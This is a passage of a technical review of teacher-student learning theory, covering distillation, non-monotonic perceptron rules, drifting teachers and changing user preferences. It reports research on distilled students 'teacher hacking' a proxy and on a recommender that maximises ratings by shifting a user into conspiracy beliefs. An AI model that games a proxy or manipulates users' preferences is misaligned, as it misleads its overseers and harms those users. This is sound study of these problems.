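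The same assumption also makes the student look more accurate. The teacher resembles the true rule statistically, but its private directions are different, so its teacher error is 0.17 even at δ = 0. In the reduced equations, the student cannot learn these directions, and a large student ends up with about half its teacher's error. A student that copied the teacher perfectly, including these directions, would have a true error of 0.17, by the identity that links the three errors. Hara and Hino acknowledge that the full equations can produce a gap even when no factor is missing. They expect this gap to be small, but for a perfect imitator it would be larger than the gap that a mismatch of 0.05 produces in their maps.

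Language models can also get closer to their teacher while moving away from the truth. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) used a 3-billion-parameter model as the truth so that they could measure the true error. They trained smaller teachers and students on some of its answers, then trained the students further on their teachers' answers. In one test, the student made 50 passes through a fixed set of its teacher's answers to 200,000 prompts. On held-out prompts, its distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the 3-billion-parameter model first fell and then rose.

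This did not happen when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. The cause is therefore different from the one in Hara and Hino's model, where every example is new. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that a departure from a power law in how the distance from the teacher changes over training time can serve as a warning sign, which can be checked without access to the truth. This sign could not reveal a missing factor, because a missing factor leaves the whole imitation curve unchanged. It may also be unreliable for the problem they studied. When they used fewer prompts and more answers to each, the distance from the teacher followed almost the same curve, but the student ended up further from the large model.

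Hara and Hino also simplify the teacher, giving it as many units as the true rule and removing a single factor that is independent of everything else. Real teachers probably lack several factors and may also have too few units. But missing factors are often correlated with ones the teacher has. If cattle with denser muscle also tend to have a larger girth, a foreman who learned from the scales would rely more on girth and so capture part of the effect of muscle density.

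### Telling a deficient teacher from an undersized student

Hara and Hino propose using the imitation error, and the gap between it and the true error, to tell the two failures apart. If the imitation error is small and the gap is large, the teacher probably lacks part of the rule. If the imitation error is large and the gap is small, the student is probably too small.

Measuring the gap requires some access to the true rule, since the labels and the loss curve are the same whether δ is 0 or 0.15. For the same reason, if training stops once the imitation error has settled, the student may still be far from the true rule.

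A large gap shows that the teacher is deficient, but a better teacher may still not help. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear models in which the teacher and the student each see only some features of the input. It compares a student trained by the best such teacher with the same student trained on true outcomes, both with unlimited data. The first student's extra error is half the mean square of the part of the true rule that the student could represent but the teacher lacks.

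Suppose muscle density adds or subtracts 20 kg for a typical animal and is unrelated to height and girth, and the foreman knows nothing about it. Learning from him adds an error of ½ × 20² = 200 for a trainee who could learn to judge density, but none for a trainee who could not, since she would do no better if she learned from the scales. Both trainees can imitate the foreman perfectly, and both then have a gap of 200. Telling them apart would require training each on true weights and seeing who improves.

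In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, better teachers were harder for students to match, and beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student. The paper fits a formula to language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, in which the student's loss on real text is the teacher's loss plus a term for the student's ability to mimic the teacher. Both parts can be measured because the true outcome is the next word of a real document, and the formula's predictions were accurate to about 1%. Replacing a deficient teacher with a much stronger one may therefore reduce the error that comes from the teacher but increase the error that comes from imperfect imitation.

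When the true rule is unavailable, Hara and Hino suggest using other references, including other teachers. This works only if the other teachers do not lack the same factor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. So agreement between models is weak evidence that a teacher has the whole rule. Checking 400 randomly chosen answers against the law is enough to estimate a teacher's accuracy to within about five percentage points.

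## A perceptron taught by a rule it cannot represent

A student can fail even with a perfect teacher if it cannot represent the rule. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) called such rules unrealizable and found that approximations that predict learning curves well for learnable rules generally fail for unrealizable ones. In *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron*, Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima (1997) solved one example in detail. Their teacher is the true rule, so the true error and the imitation error are the same, and any remaining error comes from the student's form or how it is trained.

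### The teacher and the lowest possible error

The teacher computes a weighted sum of its inputs, scaled so that the result v follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An ordinary perceptron would answer with the sign of v. This teacher does so only when v lies between −a and a, and gives the opposite answer outside that range:

answer = sign[v(a − v)(a + v)]

Here v is an animal's weight relative to the average. Such a foreman sends moderately heavy and very light animals to one pen and the rest to another. His trainee has to sort them with a single cut-off at the average.

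The student is an ordinary perceptron, whose answer changes at one plane in input space, while the teacher's answer changes at three parallel planes. The student can therefore copy the teacher only if the width a is infinite or zero. If a is zero, the student's weights must point the opposite way to the teacher's.

A perfectly aligned student is wrong whenever |v| > a. Its error is 2H(a), where H(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a. This error is 0.046 at a = 2 but 0.62 at a = 0.5. A student that points the opposite way is wrong whenever |v| < a, so its error is 1 − 2H(a).

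To compare the directions in between, let θ be the angle between the two weight vectors. A small turn of the student changes its answers only for inputs on its own boundary, and the error changes with θ at the rate

(1/π) × [1 − 2 exp(−a²/(2 sin²θ))]

The exponential is the share of these boundary inputs for which v is beyond a, with each input weighted by the size of v because a turn moves the boundary faster past inputs further from the teacher's central plane. If this share is below one half, turning away from the teacher raises the error.

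When a is above √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, the share is below one half at every angle, and the aligned student is the best one. At smaller widths, the error has a second minimum where sin θ = a/1.18 and the student points mostly away from the teacher. Inoue and colleagues found that this second minimum has a lower error than the aligned student when a is below about 0.80. At a = 0.5 it lies at 155 degrees, with an error of 29%, compared with 38% for a student pointing directly opposite the teacher. The rule is hardest at a width of about 0.8, where no student of this form can have an error much below 42%.

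### Three ways to train the student

All three training rules are on-line. Let T be the teacher's answer, x the input, and u the student's weighted sum, scaled the same way as v.

- Hebbian learning adds Tx to the weights after every example.
- Perceptron learning adds Tx only when the student's answer is wrong.
- AdaTron learning adds |u|Tx when the answer is wrong, so the correction is larger the further the input lies on the wrong side of the student's boundary.

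Of the three algorithms, AdaTron learns a learnable rule fastest. With α examples per weight, its error eventually falls as 1/α, compared with 1/√α for Hebbian learning and 1/α^(1/3) for perceptron learning. At 100 examples per weight, the large-sample formulas give errors of about 1.5% for AdaTron, 4% for Hebbian learning and 6% for perceptron learning.

The order of the training rules changes when the student cannot represent the teacher's rule. Inoue and Nishimori compared the three training rules on the same teacher in *On-Line AdaTron Learning of Unlearnable Rules*. The table shows the errors that remain with unlimited examples, calculated from the equations for each training rule.

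| Width a | Lowest possible | Hebbian | Perceptron | AdaTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 38% | 31% | 33% |
| 1 | 32% | 68% | 49% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 13% | 46% | 48% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 28% | 39% |

Hebbian learning reaches the lowest possible error at every width above 1.18. Perceptron and AdaTron learning do not reach it at any width in the table, and AdaTron's error is never lower than that of perceptron learning.

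### Why Hebbian learning succeeds above 1.18

Each Hebbian step pushes the weights towards the teacher's if v is between −a and a, and away from them if it is not, in proportion to the size of v. The inputs beyond a account for a share exp(−a²/2) of the total push, so the net push is proportional to

1 − 2 exp(−a²/2)

This is 0.73 at a = 2 and zero at a = 1.18. Pushes along the teacher's direction add up in proportion to the number of examples, while pushes in other directions are random, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. The student therefore aligns with the teacher's direction when the net push is positive, but slowly. At a = 2 its error is about 4.6% + 55%/√α, where α is the number of examples per weight. That is 10% at α = 100 and 5.1% at α = 10,000.

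The same number determines where perceptron learning stops. If S is the student's answer, the perceptron step equals ½(T − S)x, which is zero when the two agree. Once training has settled, the average step along the teacher's direction must be zero. The teacher's answers contribute 1 − 2 exp(−a²/2) to it and the student's contribute −ρ, where ρ is their overlap, so

ρ = 1 − 2 exp(−a²/2)

At a = 2 the overlap stays at 0.73, which gives the 28% in the table. An aligned student would get only 4.6% of the labels wrong, but these labels belong to inputs with large v. They reduce the overlap as much as randomly flipping 13.5% of the labels would on a learnable rule.

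A perceptron student keeps making mistakes, so it keeps updating its weights. Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, describe it as circling the teacher at a constant angle, whereas a Hebbian student settles in one direction. (They then use the circling perceptron as the teacher of a second student.) A smaller constant learning rate does not help, because the weight vector ends up proportionally shorter and each update turns it just as far. A Hebbian student's weight vector keeps growing, so each new update turns it less.

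Perceptron and AdaTron students also approach their limits exponentially fast. Inoue and colleagues suggest this is because many weight vectors lie at a given angle to the teacher, while only one direction is perfectly aligned. Because the learning curve flattens early, an experimenter could easily mistake 28% for the best the student can do.

### Why AdaTron goes from fastest to worst

On a learnable rule, a nearly aligned student makes mistakes only on inputs close to its boundary, where |u| is small. AdaTron's corrections therefore shrink as the student improves, and they hardly disturb weights that are already good. Perceptron corrections stay the same size, which is why perceptron learning is much slower.

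With the non-monotonic teacher, most of a nearly aligned student's mistakes are on inputs beyond a. At a = 2 these inputs have an average |u| of about 2.4, three times the average over all inputs, so AdaTron makes its largest corrections for examples that an aligned student cannot get right. On average, its corrections turn the student away from the teacher once the overlap is high enough, above about 0.83 at a = 2. Even a student whose steps were tiny compared with its weights would therefore stop at that overlap, with an error of 24%. The average perceptron correction turns the student towards the teacher for any a above 1.18, and only the randomness of the steps keeps the student from aligning.

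Risau-Gusman and Gordon, in *Statistical Mechanics of Soft Margin Classifiers*, found a similar effect in batch learning. Soft margin classifiers minimise a penalty that grows with an example's distance on the wrong side of the boundary. In this case the teacher had two parallel planes, so the student's unavoidable errors were again far from its boundary. With large training sets, a penalty that grew with the square of the distance led to more training errors than one that grew in proportion to it, because the student misclassified learnable examples near the boundary to reduce the penalty for distant ones. Both versions still approached the lowest possible error as the training set grew.

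### When longer training makes the student worse

Below a width of 1.18, the net Hebbian update along the teacher's direction is negative, so the student turns to point the opposite way. Its final error is 1 − 2H(a). For widths between 0.674 and 1.18, this exceeds one half, so the student does worse than guessing even with unlimited training. Risau-Gusman and Gordon's soft margin classifiers reach the same error in that range.

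On the way there, the student passes through the second minimum. At a = 0.5 its error falls from 50% to 29% and then climbs to 38%. At a = 1 it falls only to 47% before rising to 68%. Inoue and colleagues call this over-training, and it occurs at every width below 1.18, even though every example is new. *Dynamics of on-line Hebbian learning with structurally unrealizable restricted training sets* (2001) solves the case where the student reuses a limited set of examples, and finds that as the set grows, the error approaches the same limit.

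One remedy is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This keeps the student from turning all the way, and with the right strength the student stops at the second minimum. But that strength depends on a, which is not available to the student.

The other remedy is to train only on inputs that lie on the student's current boundary. These are the inputs whose answers change when the student turns, so the average Hebbian step now turns it in the direction that lowers the error. The method does not require knowing a. When a is below 0.80, it brings the student to the lowest possible error. Between 0.80 and 1.18, it prevents over-training but leads to the wrong minimum. At a = 1, for example, the student's error stays at 47%, although 32% is possible. Above 1.18, the student aligns faster than with random inputs, because near alignment its boundary inputs all have small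 v and the teacher's reversed answers no longer affect it.

### What a better learning rate repairs

If only random steps keep a perceptron student from aligning with the teacher, shrinking those steps relative to the weights should let it align. Inoue and colleagues calculated the learning rate that increases the overlap fastest at each moment. With this rate, the student's error reaches 2H(a) at widths a above 1.18. At a = 2 and 100 examples per weight, the error is about 7%, compared with 10% for Hebbian learning.

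The ideal learning rate depends on a, but a simpler schedule also works when a is above 1.18. This schedule sets the rate to a constant times the length of the student's weight vector, divided by the number of examples seen so far per weight. If the constant is too small, the error still approaches 2H(a), but more slowly.

At a width of 1.18, the ideal rate is zero and the student learns nothing. Below that width, the rate becomes negative for a student with a positive overlap, so the student must move against the teacher's answers. This requires knowing that a is small. With that knowledge, the student can still reach the lowest possible error down to a width of 0.80. Below 0.80, the method no longer reaches it, because it drives the student towards alignment when the second minimum has a lower error. At a = 0.5, it would leave an error of 62%, compared with 31% for the unmodified perceptron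 rule.

Inoue and Nishimori report that the same optimisation also corrects AdaTron's failure at every width above 0.80. Their derivation covers only students already close to alignment, where the ideal AdaTron rate is negative. For a student that starts with a small overlap at a = 2, the ideal rate falls to zero at an overlap of about 0.83, and learning stops. For this student, the optimisation removes the error caused by random steps but leaves the error caused by corrections that point the wrong way.

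### Error from the student's form and error from training

A non-monotonic teacher makes it possible to separate error due to the student's form from error due to its training rule, which look the same on a learning curve. At a = 2, a perceptron student is wrong on 28% of new inputs. Its form accounts for 4.6 percentage points, which no training method can remove. The training rule accounts for the other 24 points. With AdaTron, the rule's contribution is 34 points.

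The distinction complicates Hara and Hino's diagnosis, in which a large imitation error and a small gap between true and imitation error suggest that the student is too small. Here the imitation error is 28%, and the gap is zero because the teacher is right. An engineer who followed the diagnosis would build a larger student, but changing the training rule would remove most of the error.

A student that can represent the teacher's rule may still fail to learn it. In *Generalization ability of a perceptron with non-monotonic transfer function*, Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima gave the student the teacher's non-monotonic form and width, so that zero error was possible. Hebbian and perceptron learning reached zero error at widths above 1.18. Below 1.18, both turned the student in the direction opposite to the teacher, where it was wrong on every input. Standard AdaTron learning did not reach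 zero error at any finite width, but a version with corrections adapted to the teacher's width performed well at all of them.

Another option is to keep the simple student and train it in batch mode to make as few mistakes as possible on its examples. When examples far outnumber weights, the training error is close to the true error, so the student that does best on the training set is also nearly the best on new inputs. Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima, in *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules*, conclude that this method reaches the lowest possible error at every width.

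However, that student may be hard to find. In their calculations for a = 1, the error stays high until there are about 47 examples per weight, then drops abruptly. Even then, the poor solution remains a local optimum, and a search that improves the weights gradually could stay there however many examples it had. At a = 1.3, the drop comes at about 15 examples per weight, and the poor solution disappears at about 24. These thresholds assume replica symmetry, which Risau-Gusman and Gordon think probably fails for unlearnable rules once the student can no longer fit all its examples. Seung and colleagues likewise found that such rules can produce many equally good solutions separated by high barriers, and that more randomness in training does not always increase the error.

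## A student tracking a teacher that keeps changing

The teachers so far have had fixed rules, so their students could converge. When the teacher keeps changing, the student has to keep learning just to stop its error from growing. Biehl and Schwarze introduced a solvable model of this in 1992, and Vicente and colleagues calculated how closely various students can follow the teacher. Teacher and student are both ordinary perceptrons, and the labels contain no noise. The true rule is the teacher's current rule, whereas in some other models the teacher moves around a fixed true rule. The student could represent the teacher exactly at any moment, and its error would go to zero if the teacher stopped moving.

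### The drifting perceptron

In one version of the model, all N of the teacher's weights change by small random amounts after each example, while the length of the weight vector stays at 1. The drift rate D sets the size of the changes over N examples, after which the teacher's overlap with its earlier weights is e^(−D). At D = 0.001, the teacher turns through about 2.6 degrees while the student sees N examples. Much slower drift would make no difference on this time scale, and no on-line student could follow much faster drift.

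In the other version, the teacher turns directly away from the student's current weights after each example, which is the worst direction for the student. For small D, both teachers turn through about √(2D) radians over N examples.

Vicente and colleagues compare students that use different amounts of information. The annealed Hebb student uses Hebbian learning with steps that shrink relative to its weights as it approaches the teacher. The best student also uses its own weighted sum, making its largest corrections when it was confidently wrong and almost none when it was confidently right. "Best" means that, of all steps along the current input, it takes the one that lowers the expected error fastest at that moment.

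### The balance between learning and drift

Let e be the error and α the number of examples per weight. With a fixed teacher, the best student's error eventually falls as 0.88/α. Differentiating this shows that the error falls at a rate of e²/0.88, so learning slows as the student improves.

Random drift works against this. In a space with very many dimensions, a random step by the teacher is almost exactly at right angles to the line between teacher and student. By Pythagoras, such steps add a fixed amount to the square of the angle between them, 2D for every N examples. The angle is πe, so drift alone raises the error at a rate of D/(π²e). Together,

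de/dα = D/(π²e) − e²/0.88

The error is steady when the two terms are equal, which gives e³ = 0.88 D/π², or

tracking error = 0.45 × D^(1/3)

The tracking error cannot be zero when D is above zero. As the error shrinks, the learning term vanishes and the drift term grows, so the two are always equal at some positive error.

The same method gives the other results. The annealed Hebb student learns a fixed rule more slowly, with an error of 0.40/√α, so its learning term is e³/0.32. A teacher that moves away from the student widens the angle by √(2D) for every N examples, so the drift term is √(2D)/π regardless of the error. The table shows the resulting formulas, which hold for small D, and their values at two drift rates.

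| Student and drift | Tracking error | D = 0.001 | D = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student, random drift | 0.45 × D^(1/3) | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| Annealed Hebb, random drift | 0.42 × D^(1/4) | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Best student, teacher moving away | 0.63 × D^(1/4) | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Annealed Hebb, teacher moving away | 0.52 × D^(1/6) | 16.5% | 5.2% |

When the teacher drifts randomly, making the drift a thousand times slower reduces the best student's error only tenfold. When the teacher moves away from the student, the same change reduces the annealed Hebb student's error about threefold. Under random drift at D = 0.001, the best student's error never falls below the level it would reach with a fixed teacher after about 20 examples per weight, however long it trains. At D = 0.000001, that limit corresponds to about 200 examples per weight.

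Simulations with 5,000 weights followed the predicted curves closely, even in single runs.

### Learning speed and the drift exponent

The power of D in each formula follows from how fast the student learns a fixed rule. If its error falls as 1/α^b, its learning term is proportional to e^(1 + 1/b). Setting this equal to the drift term gives

random drift: e proportional to D^(1/(2 + 1/b))

teacher moving away: e proportional to D^(1/(2 + 2/b))

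For the best student b is 1, and for annealed Hebb it is ½. For the standard perceptron rule with a fixed learning rate, b is only ⅓, so the tracking error scales as D^(1/5) or D^(1/8), and slowing the drift a thousandfold cuts it by a factor of 4.0 or 2.4. If a student's error fell exponentially with a fixed teacher, the fastest possible in these problems, its tracking error would be proportional to √D, and the same slowing would cut it by a factor of 32.

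The relation assumes that the same term governs learning with and without drift. Vicente and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, slowing the drift helps even less than the formulas suggest.

Hebbian learning without annealing learns a fixed rule as fast as the annealed version, but it cannot follow a drifting one because its weight vector keeps growing. That growth let it settle on the best direction for the non-monotonic teacher. When the teacher drifts randomly, however, old labels eventually outweigh recent ones, and the error rises back towards one half.

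The best student's step size depends on its current overlap with the teacher, so when the teacher moves away, the steps get larger and old examples lose influence. The student therefore needs neither a separate mechanism for forgetting nor the value of D. A real student cannot observe the overlap, but it can estimate it from a running average of its recent mistakes. Vicente and colleagues tested such a student with 1,000 weights on a teacher whose drift rate rose and fell periodically, and it kept up. They also tested a teacher whose rule stayed constant for ten examples per weight and then jumped to an unrelated one. Students that used the running average adapted to each new rule, while the plain Hebbian student largely kept to the first. None of these tests combined drift with label noise, which would raise the running average in much the same way as drift.

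### A window of recent examples

Computer scientists have studied the same problem without assuming a particular kind of drift. In their version, the teacher's rule may change after every example, as long as the new rule disagrees with the previous one on at most a fraction Δ of inputs. Helmbold and Long analysed a student that keeps only the last m examples and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) summarises and extends this work.

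A long window contains stale labels, and a short one contains too few. The oldest label in the window comes from a rule that may disagree with the current one on a fraction mΔ of inputs, and the average label from one that disagrees on about half as many. Learning from m examples also leaves an error of about d/m, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different rules the student can represent. For a perceptron without a threshold, d is the number of weights. Leaving out constants and a logarithm,

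error ≈ mΔ/2 + d/m

With 100 weights and Δ equal to two in a million, the best window holds 10,000 examples, and each term contributes 1%, for a total error of 2%. Windows of 5,000 and 20,000 examples both give 2.5%. In general, the best window is proportional to √(d/Δ) and its error to √(dΔ). Helmbold and Long also proved that no method can guarantee a better rate than √(dΔ) for perceptrons.

This arithmetic reproduces the best student's exponents. If the teacher steadily moves away, Δ is proportional to √D/N, so √(dΔ) is proportional to D^(1/4). Hanneke and colleagues assume that the sequence of rules does not depend on the examples, whereas this teacher responds to the student, but the scaling is the same. Under random drift, most of the steps cancel out, so the disagreement with an old label grows only with the square root of its age. If the window holds a examples per weight, the error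 from outdated labels is then proportional to √(Da), and the error from having too few examples is proportional to 1/a. The best a is proportional to D^(−1/3), which makes the error proportional to D^(1/3). The formula with Δ would greatly overestimate the error here because it adds up the steps as if they all went in the same direction.

Choosing the window this way requires knowing how fast the teacher drifts. Hanneke and colleagues give a method that doesn't. The student looks for the longest window in which some single rule makes at most about d mistakes, up to a logarithmic factor, on every recent stretch, and uses the rule that fits best. Apart from constant factors and a small allowance for bad luck, its error is as low as the guarantee for the best window chosen with known drift rates. The rates can vary in any way, including sudden jumps. But the student treats mistakes as evidence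 of drift, which makes sense only if the labels are otherwise clean. If a tenth of the labels were flipped at random, no rule would fit a long window well enough, and the student would discard good data.

Hanneke and colleagues also show that, for perceptrons, a student's average error can go to zero only if the total drift grows more slowly than the number of examples, as it does when the changes shrink or become rarer. If the drift rate stays constant, some error always remains. In their proof, the teacher tosses a coin before each example to decide whether to turn, and no student can predict the toss.

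Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can take an impractical amount of computation. For perceptrons with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Hanneke and colleagues describe a fast method whose error is nearly as low as that rule's. It needs labels only for inputs close to the student's current boundary, so the fraction of examples that need labels is roughly the error rate, up to logarithmic factors. That would be useful if each label came from a paid rater.

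### Students with hidden units

Drift can also prevent a more complex student from using its full capacity. In *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020), Straat, Abadi and colleagues studied soft committee machines in which the teacher and student each have two hidden units. The teacher's two weight vectors drift at random but stay at right angles to each other. As with a fixed teacher, the error stays on a plateau until each of the student's units specialises in one of the teacher's.

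Drift lengthens the plateau and raises the error both during and after it. Above a critical drift rate, the units never specialise, and the student can follow only a crude approximation of the rule. The critical rate was about 0.06 for S-shaped hidden units and 0.23 for rectified linear units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones. These rates are in units that include the learning rate, and do not correspond directly to D. Just below the critical rate, students with S-shaped units specialised but ended with a higher error than on the plateau, because their weights had grown too large.

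The standard remedy for stale data in such a network is weight decay, which makes the contribution of each example fade exponentially. Straat and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay lowered the final error for both kinds of unit. The usable range was narrow for S-shaped units, which at a drift rate of 0.03 did not specialise at all if the decay rate was above 0.026. Rectified linear units at a drift rate of 0.2 could specialise up to a decay rate of about 1.1, and moderate decay also shortened the plateau.

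Forgetting is less useful if the teacher's rule stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Straat and colleagues also studied a classifier that represents each of two classes by a typical example, and varied the proportions of the classes during training. Weight decay did not clearly help there. The classifier already adapted quickly, and decay mainly limited how far its boundary could shift.

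### Preferences that change

People's preferences also drift, while a typical reward model learns from comparisons collected over a limited period and then stays fixed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, calculate the cost in a simple case. At some point, a fraction f of users reverse their preferences, so that their favourite option becomes the one they like least. A policy that keeps choosing the best option according to the old reward model then accumulates a regret of at least

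f × (number of later interactions) × (average gap)

where regret is the total reward lost compared with the best choices, and the gap is the difference in reward between the new favourite and the old one. If a tenth of users reverse their preferences and the gap is 0.4, the loss is 40 after 1,000 interactions and 400 after 10,000.

An agent can adapt to abrupt changes with few mistakes if feedback is clear. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a user who switches preference at most K times and whose feedback after a mistake reveals the right action. An agent that updates after each such mistake makes on the order of K mistakes in total, however long it runs. Without feedback, even one switch at an unknown time causes losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If there are two actions and the switch is equally likely at any point, the best agent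 without feedback changes its action halfway through and is wrong a quarter of the time on average. A few abrupt switches add up to a limited amount of drift, so the average error can go to zero, as in Hanneke and colleagues' condition. If preferences shift continuously, some tracking error remains even with perfect feedback.

Unlike the perceptron student, deployed systems receive feedback only on the answer they showed, so a system that is confident in its old predictions may never try the answer that the user would now prefer. It has to explore, which wastes effort if preferences have not changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that no fixed rate of exploration is best for both stable and changing preferences. Their method explores more for users whose recent ratings it predicted badly.

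The new method also forgets selectively. It records how much evidence it has in each direction of its feature space, and raises its uncertainty only in directions where a prediction was surprisingly wrong. For example, a user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still cares about accuracy, but a sliding window would discard what the system had learned about both preferences.

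Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people of answers from 21 language models, and simulated changes in some of the users' preferences. At a moderate level of change, a reward model without updates averaged 0.480, compared with 0.537 for choosing answers at random. Selective forgetting scored 0.040 higher than a model that was updated but did not explore, and 0.03 to 0.10 higher than methods that forgot everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as the model that did not explore. Because the changes were simulated, the results show the advantage of selective forgetting when only some preferences change, but not how often real preferences change this way.

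### Refreshing the reference policy

A policy can lag behind current preferences even if its preference data are up to date. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, but it still penalises departures from a reference policy. If the reference reflects old preferences, the penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards them.

Suppose the reference policy gives an old favourite 90% of the probability and another answer 10%, and users have come to prefer the other answer by a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the new favourite by e, which raises its probability to only 23%. More data on the same preferences would not change this. If engineers then make the new policy the reference and train again, the probability rises to 45%, and after another round to 69%. However, the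 penalty then limits only the change in each round, not the total distance from the original policy.

Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, analyse refreshing the reference in a model where preferences drift and the learner uses a sliding window of comparisons. They conclude that regular refreshing can make the regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, whereas a fixed reference can cause a loss in every round. Their bound has the familiar trade-off, in which one term grows with the window and another shrinks. The bound is useful only if the total drift grows slowly enough, because if preferences moved at a constant rate, it would grow faster than the number of rounds.

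Jeon and colleagues' practical system replaces the reference only if the candidate scores better and has not moved too far from the current reference. They tested it on four tasks, scored by a program rather than by people, and the evidence that refreshing the reference helps under drift is mixed. In the task closest to the theory, a series of choices with drifting rewards, refreshing alone made no difference, with an average regret of 0.5023 either way. On a physics problem whose parameters also drifted, it cut the error to about a fifth. They attribute the remaining gains of the full system to other language models that suggested improvements.

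The same problem can arise within a single conversation. In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) gives the example of a user who says they love spicy food and ten turns later mentions a stomach ache. Liao argues that ordinary DPO passes on the reference policy's tendency to keep following the earlier statement. The paper proposes a weaker penalty for older turns and a full penalty for the current one.

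### Preferences that the system itself changes

A system that adapts to its users may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user, Bob, and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob would rate this at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further item at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore show him the material whenever more than two steps remain. Recommender systems trained on long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

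One could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, as happens when the reward model is never updated. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the reward model learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him the material even if he would otherwise have lost interest, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. The argument for updating a reward model is therefore weaker when the system causes the changes in preferences, but never updating it risks lock-in.

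The perceptron teacher that moves away resembles Bob in that its next change depends on the student's current state. The student therefore cannot treat the drift as independent of its own state, as it can when the drift is random.

The direction of the change is usually different, however. The perceptron teacher moves to where the student is most wrong, while a system that maximises ratings has an incentive to move people to where they are easiest to satisfy. The equivalent of such a system in the perceptron model is a teacher that turns towards the student. At D = 0.001, this teacher would bring the error from 50% to zero in about 35 examples per weight even if the student learned nothing, but the student's error on the teacher's original rule would still be 50%. The perceptron student also reacts only to the latest example, whereas a system trained on long-term reward can give up reward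 now to change the user and gain more later.

The perceptron model also assumes that the teacher's current rule is the right one. But it is unclear which of Bob's two sets of preferences should count, and no policy is best under both. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics may not settle this, since the same numbers can describe a change that most people would welcome. They compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change. Some reward influence that the person might not want, and others are so cautious that in many situations the system may only do nothing.

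## A student taught by a teacher that is itself still learning

When a teacher moves because it is still learning, its movements are errors, and its student does better not to follow them. A student does have to follow a drifting teacher, because that teacher defines the right answer at every moment. In 2006, Miyoshi and Okada solved a model in which a teacher learns from a fixed true rule and a student learns only from the teacher's labels. They showed that a student that learns slowly enough ends up with a lower error than its teacher.

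Suppose the foreman at the cattle market checks each estimate against a slightly unreliable scale and changes his rule to match the reading fully each time. His rule keeps shifting around the right one and never settles. A trainee who adjusts her own rule only a little after each of his estimates averages out these shifts and ends up near the right rule, although she never sees the scale.

### The two learning rules

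All three parties are linear perceptrons, with weights A for the true rule, B for the teacher and J for the student. Each adds independent noise to its outputs. In Miyoshi and Okada's main example, the noise variances are 0.2 for the true rule, 0.3 for the teacher and 0.4 for the student. Teacher and student both use the usual on-line rule for linear perceptrons. If f, t and s are the three noisy outputs for an input x, then

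new B = B + μ (f − t) x

new J = J + η (t − s) x

The teacher's learning rate is μ, the student's is η, and the inputs have length 1. The student's label for each example comes from the teacher's weights before the teacher updates on that example. Because both rates are constant, noise keeps the weights fluctuating. If either rate is above 2, the errors grow without limit.

When the number of weights N is large, five averages describe the whole process: the products A·B, A·J and B·J, and the squared lengths of B and J. Dividing them all by N gives the true rule a length of 1. With α for the number of examples per weight, the first two averages follow

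d(A·B)/dα = μ (1 − A·B)

d(A·J)/dα = η (A·B − A·J)

Both products approach 1, so in the long run B and J each consist of the true rule plus an error vector perpendicular to it. The other three averages then reduce to P, the squared length of the teacher's error vector; Q, the squared length of the student's; and C, the dot product of the two error vectors.

### The steady state

The teacher's learning corrections shrink its error vector on average, which lowers P at a rate of 2μP. They also push the vector in random directions, which raises P at a rate of μ²(P + 0.2 + 0.3). With μ = 1, the two effects balance when 2P = P + 0.5, so P = 0.5. For other values of μ, P is μ/(2 − μ) times the combined noise variance of 0.5. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) derives the same factor for gradient descent with a constant learning rate on a simple quadratic loss.

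The product C changes at the rate

−μC + η(P − C) − μη(P − C + 0.3)

With μ = 1, the terms in P − C cancel, and C settles at −0.3η. C is negative because the noise in the teacher's output enters the two updates with opposite signs. The student moves towards the noisy label, while the teacher's correction moves it away from that label.

The student's own error vector is steady when

2η(Q − C) = η²(P + Q − 2C + 0.3 + 0.4)

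which gives Q = 0.6η(1 + η)/(2 − η). Each party's error is half the squared length of its error vector, plus half the noise variances of its own output and the true rule's:

teacher's error = ½(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.50

student's error = ½(Q + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.30 + 0.3η(1 + η)/(2 − η)

The table shows these errors with and without the output noise.

| Learner and learning rate | Error with output noise | Error without it |
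|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Student, close to 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
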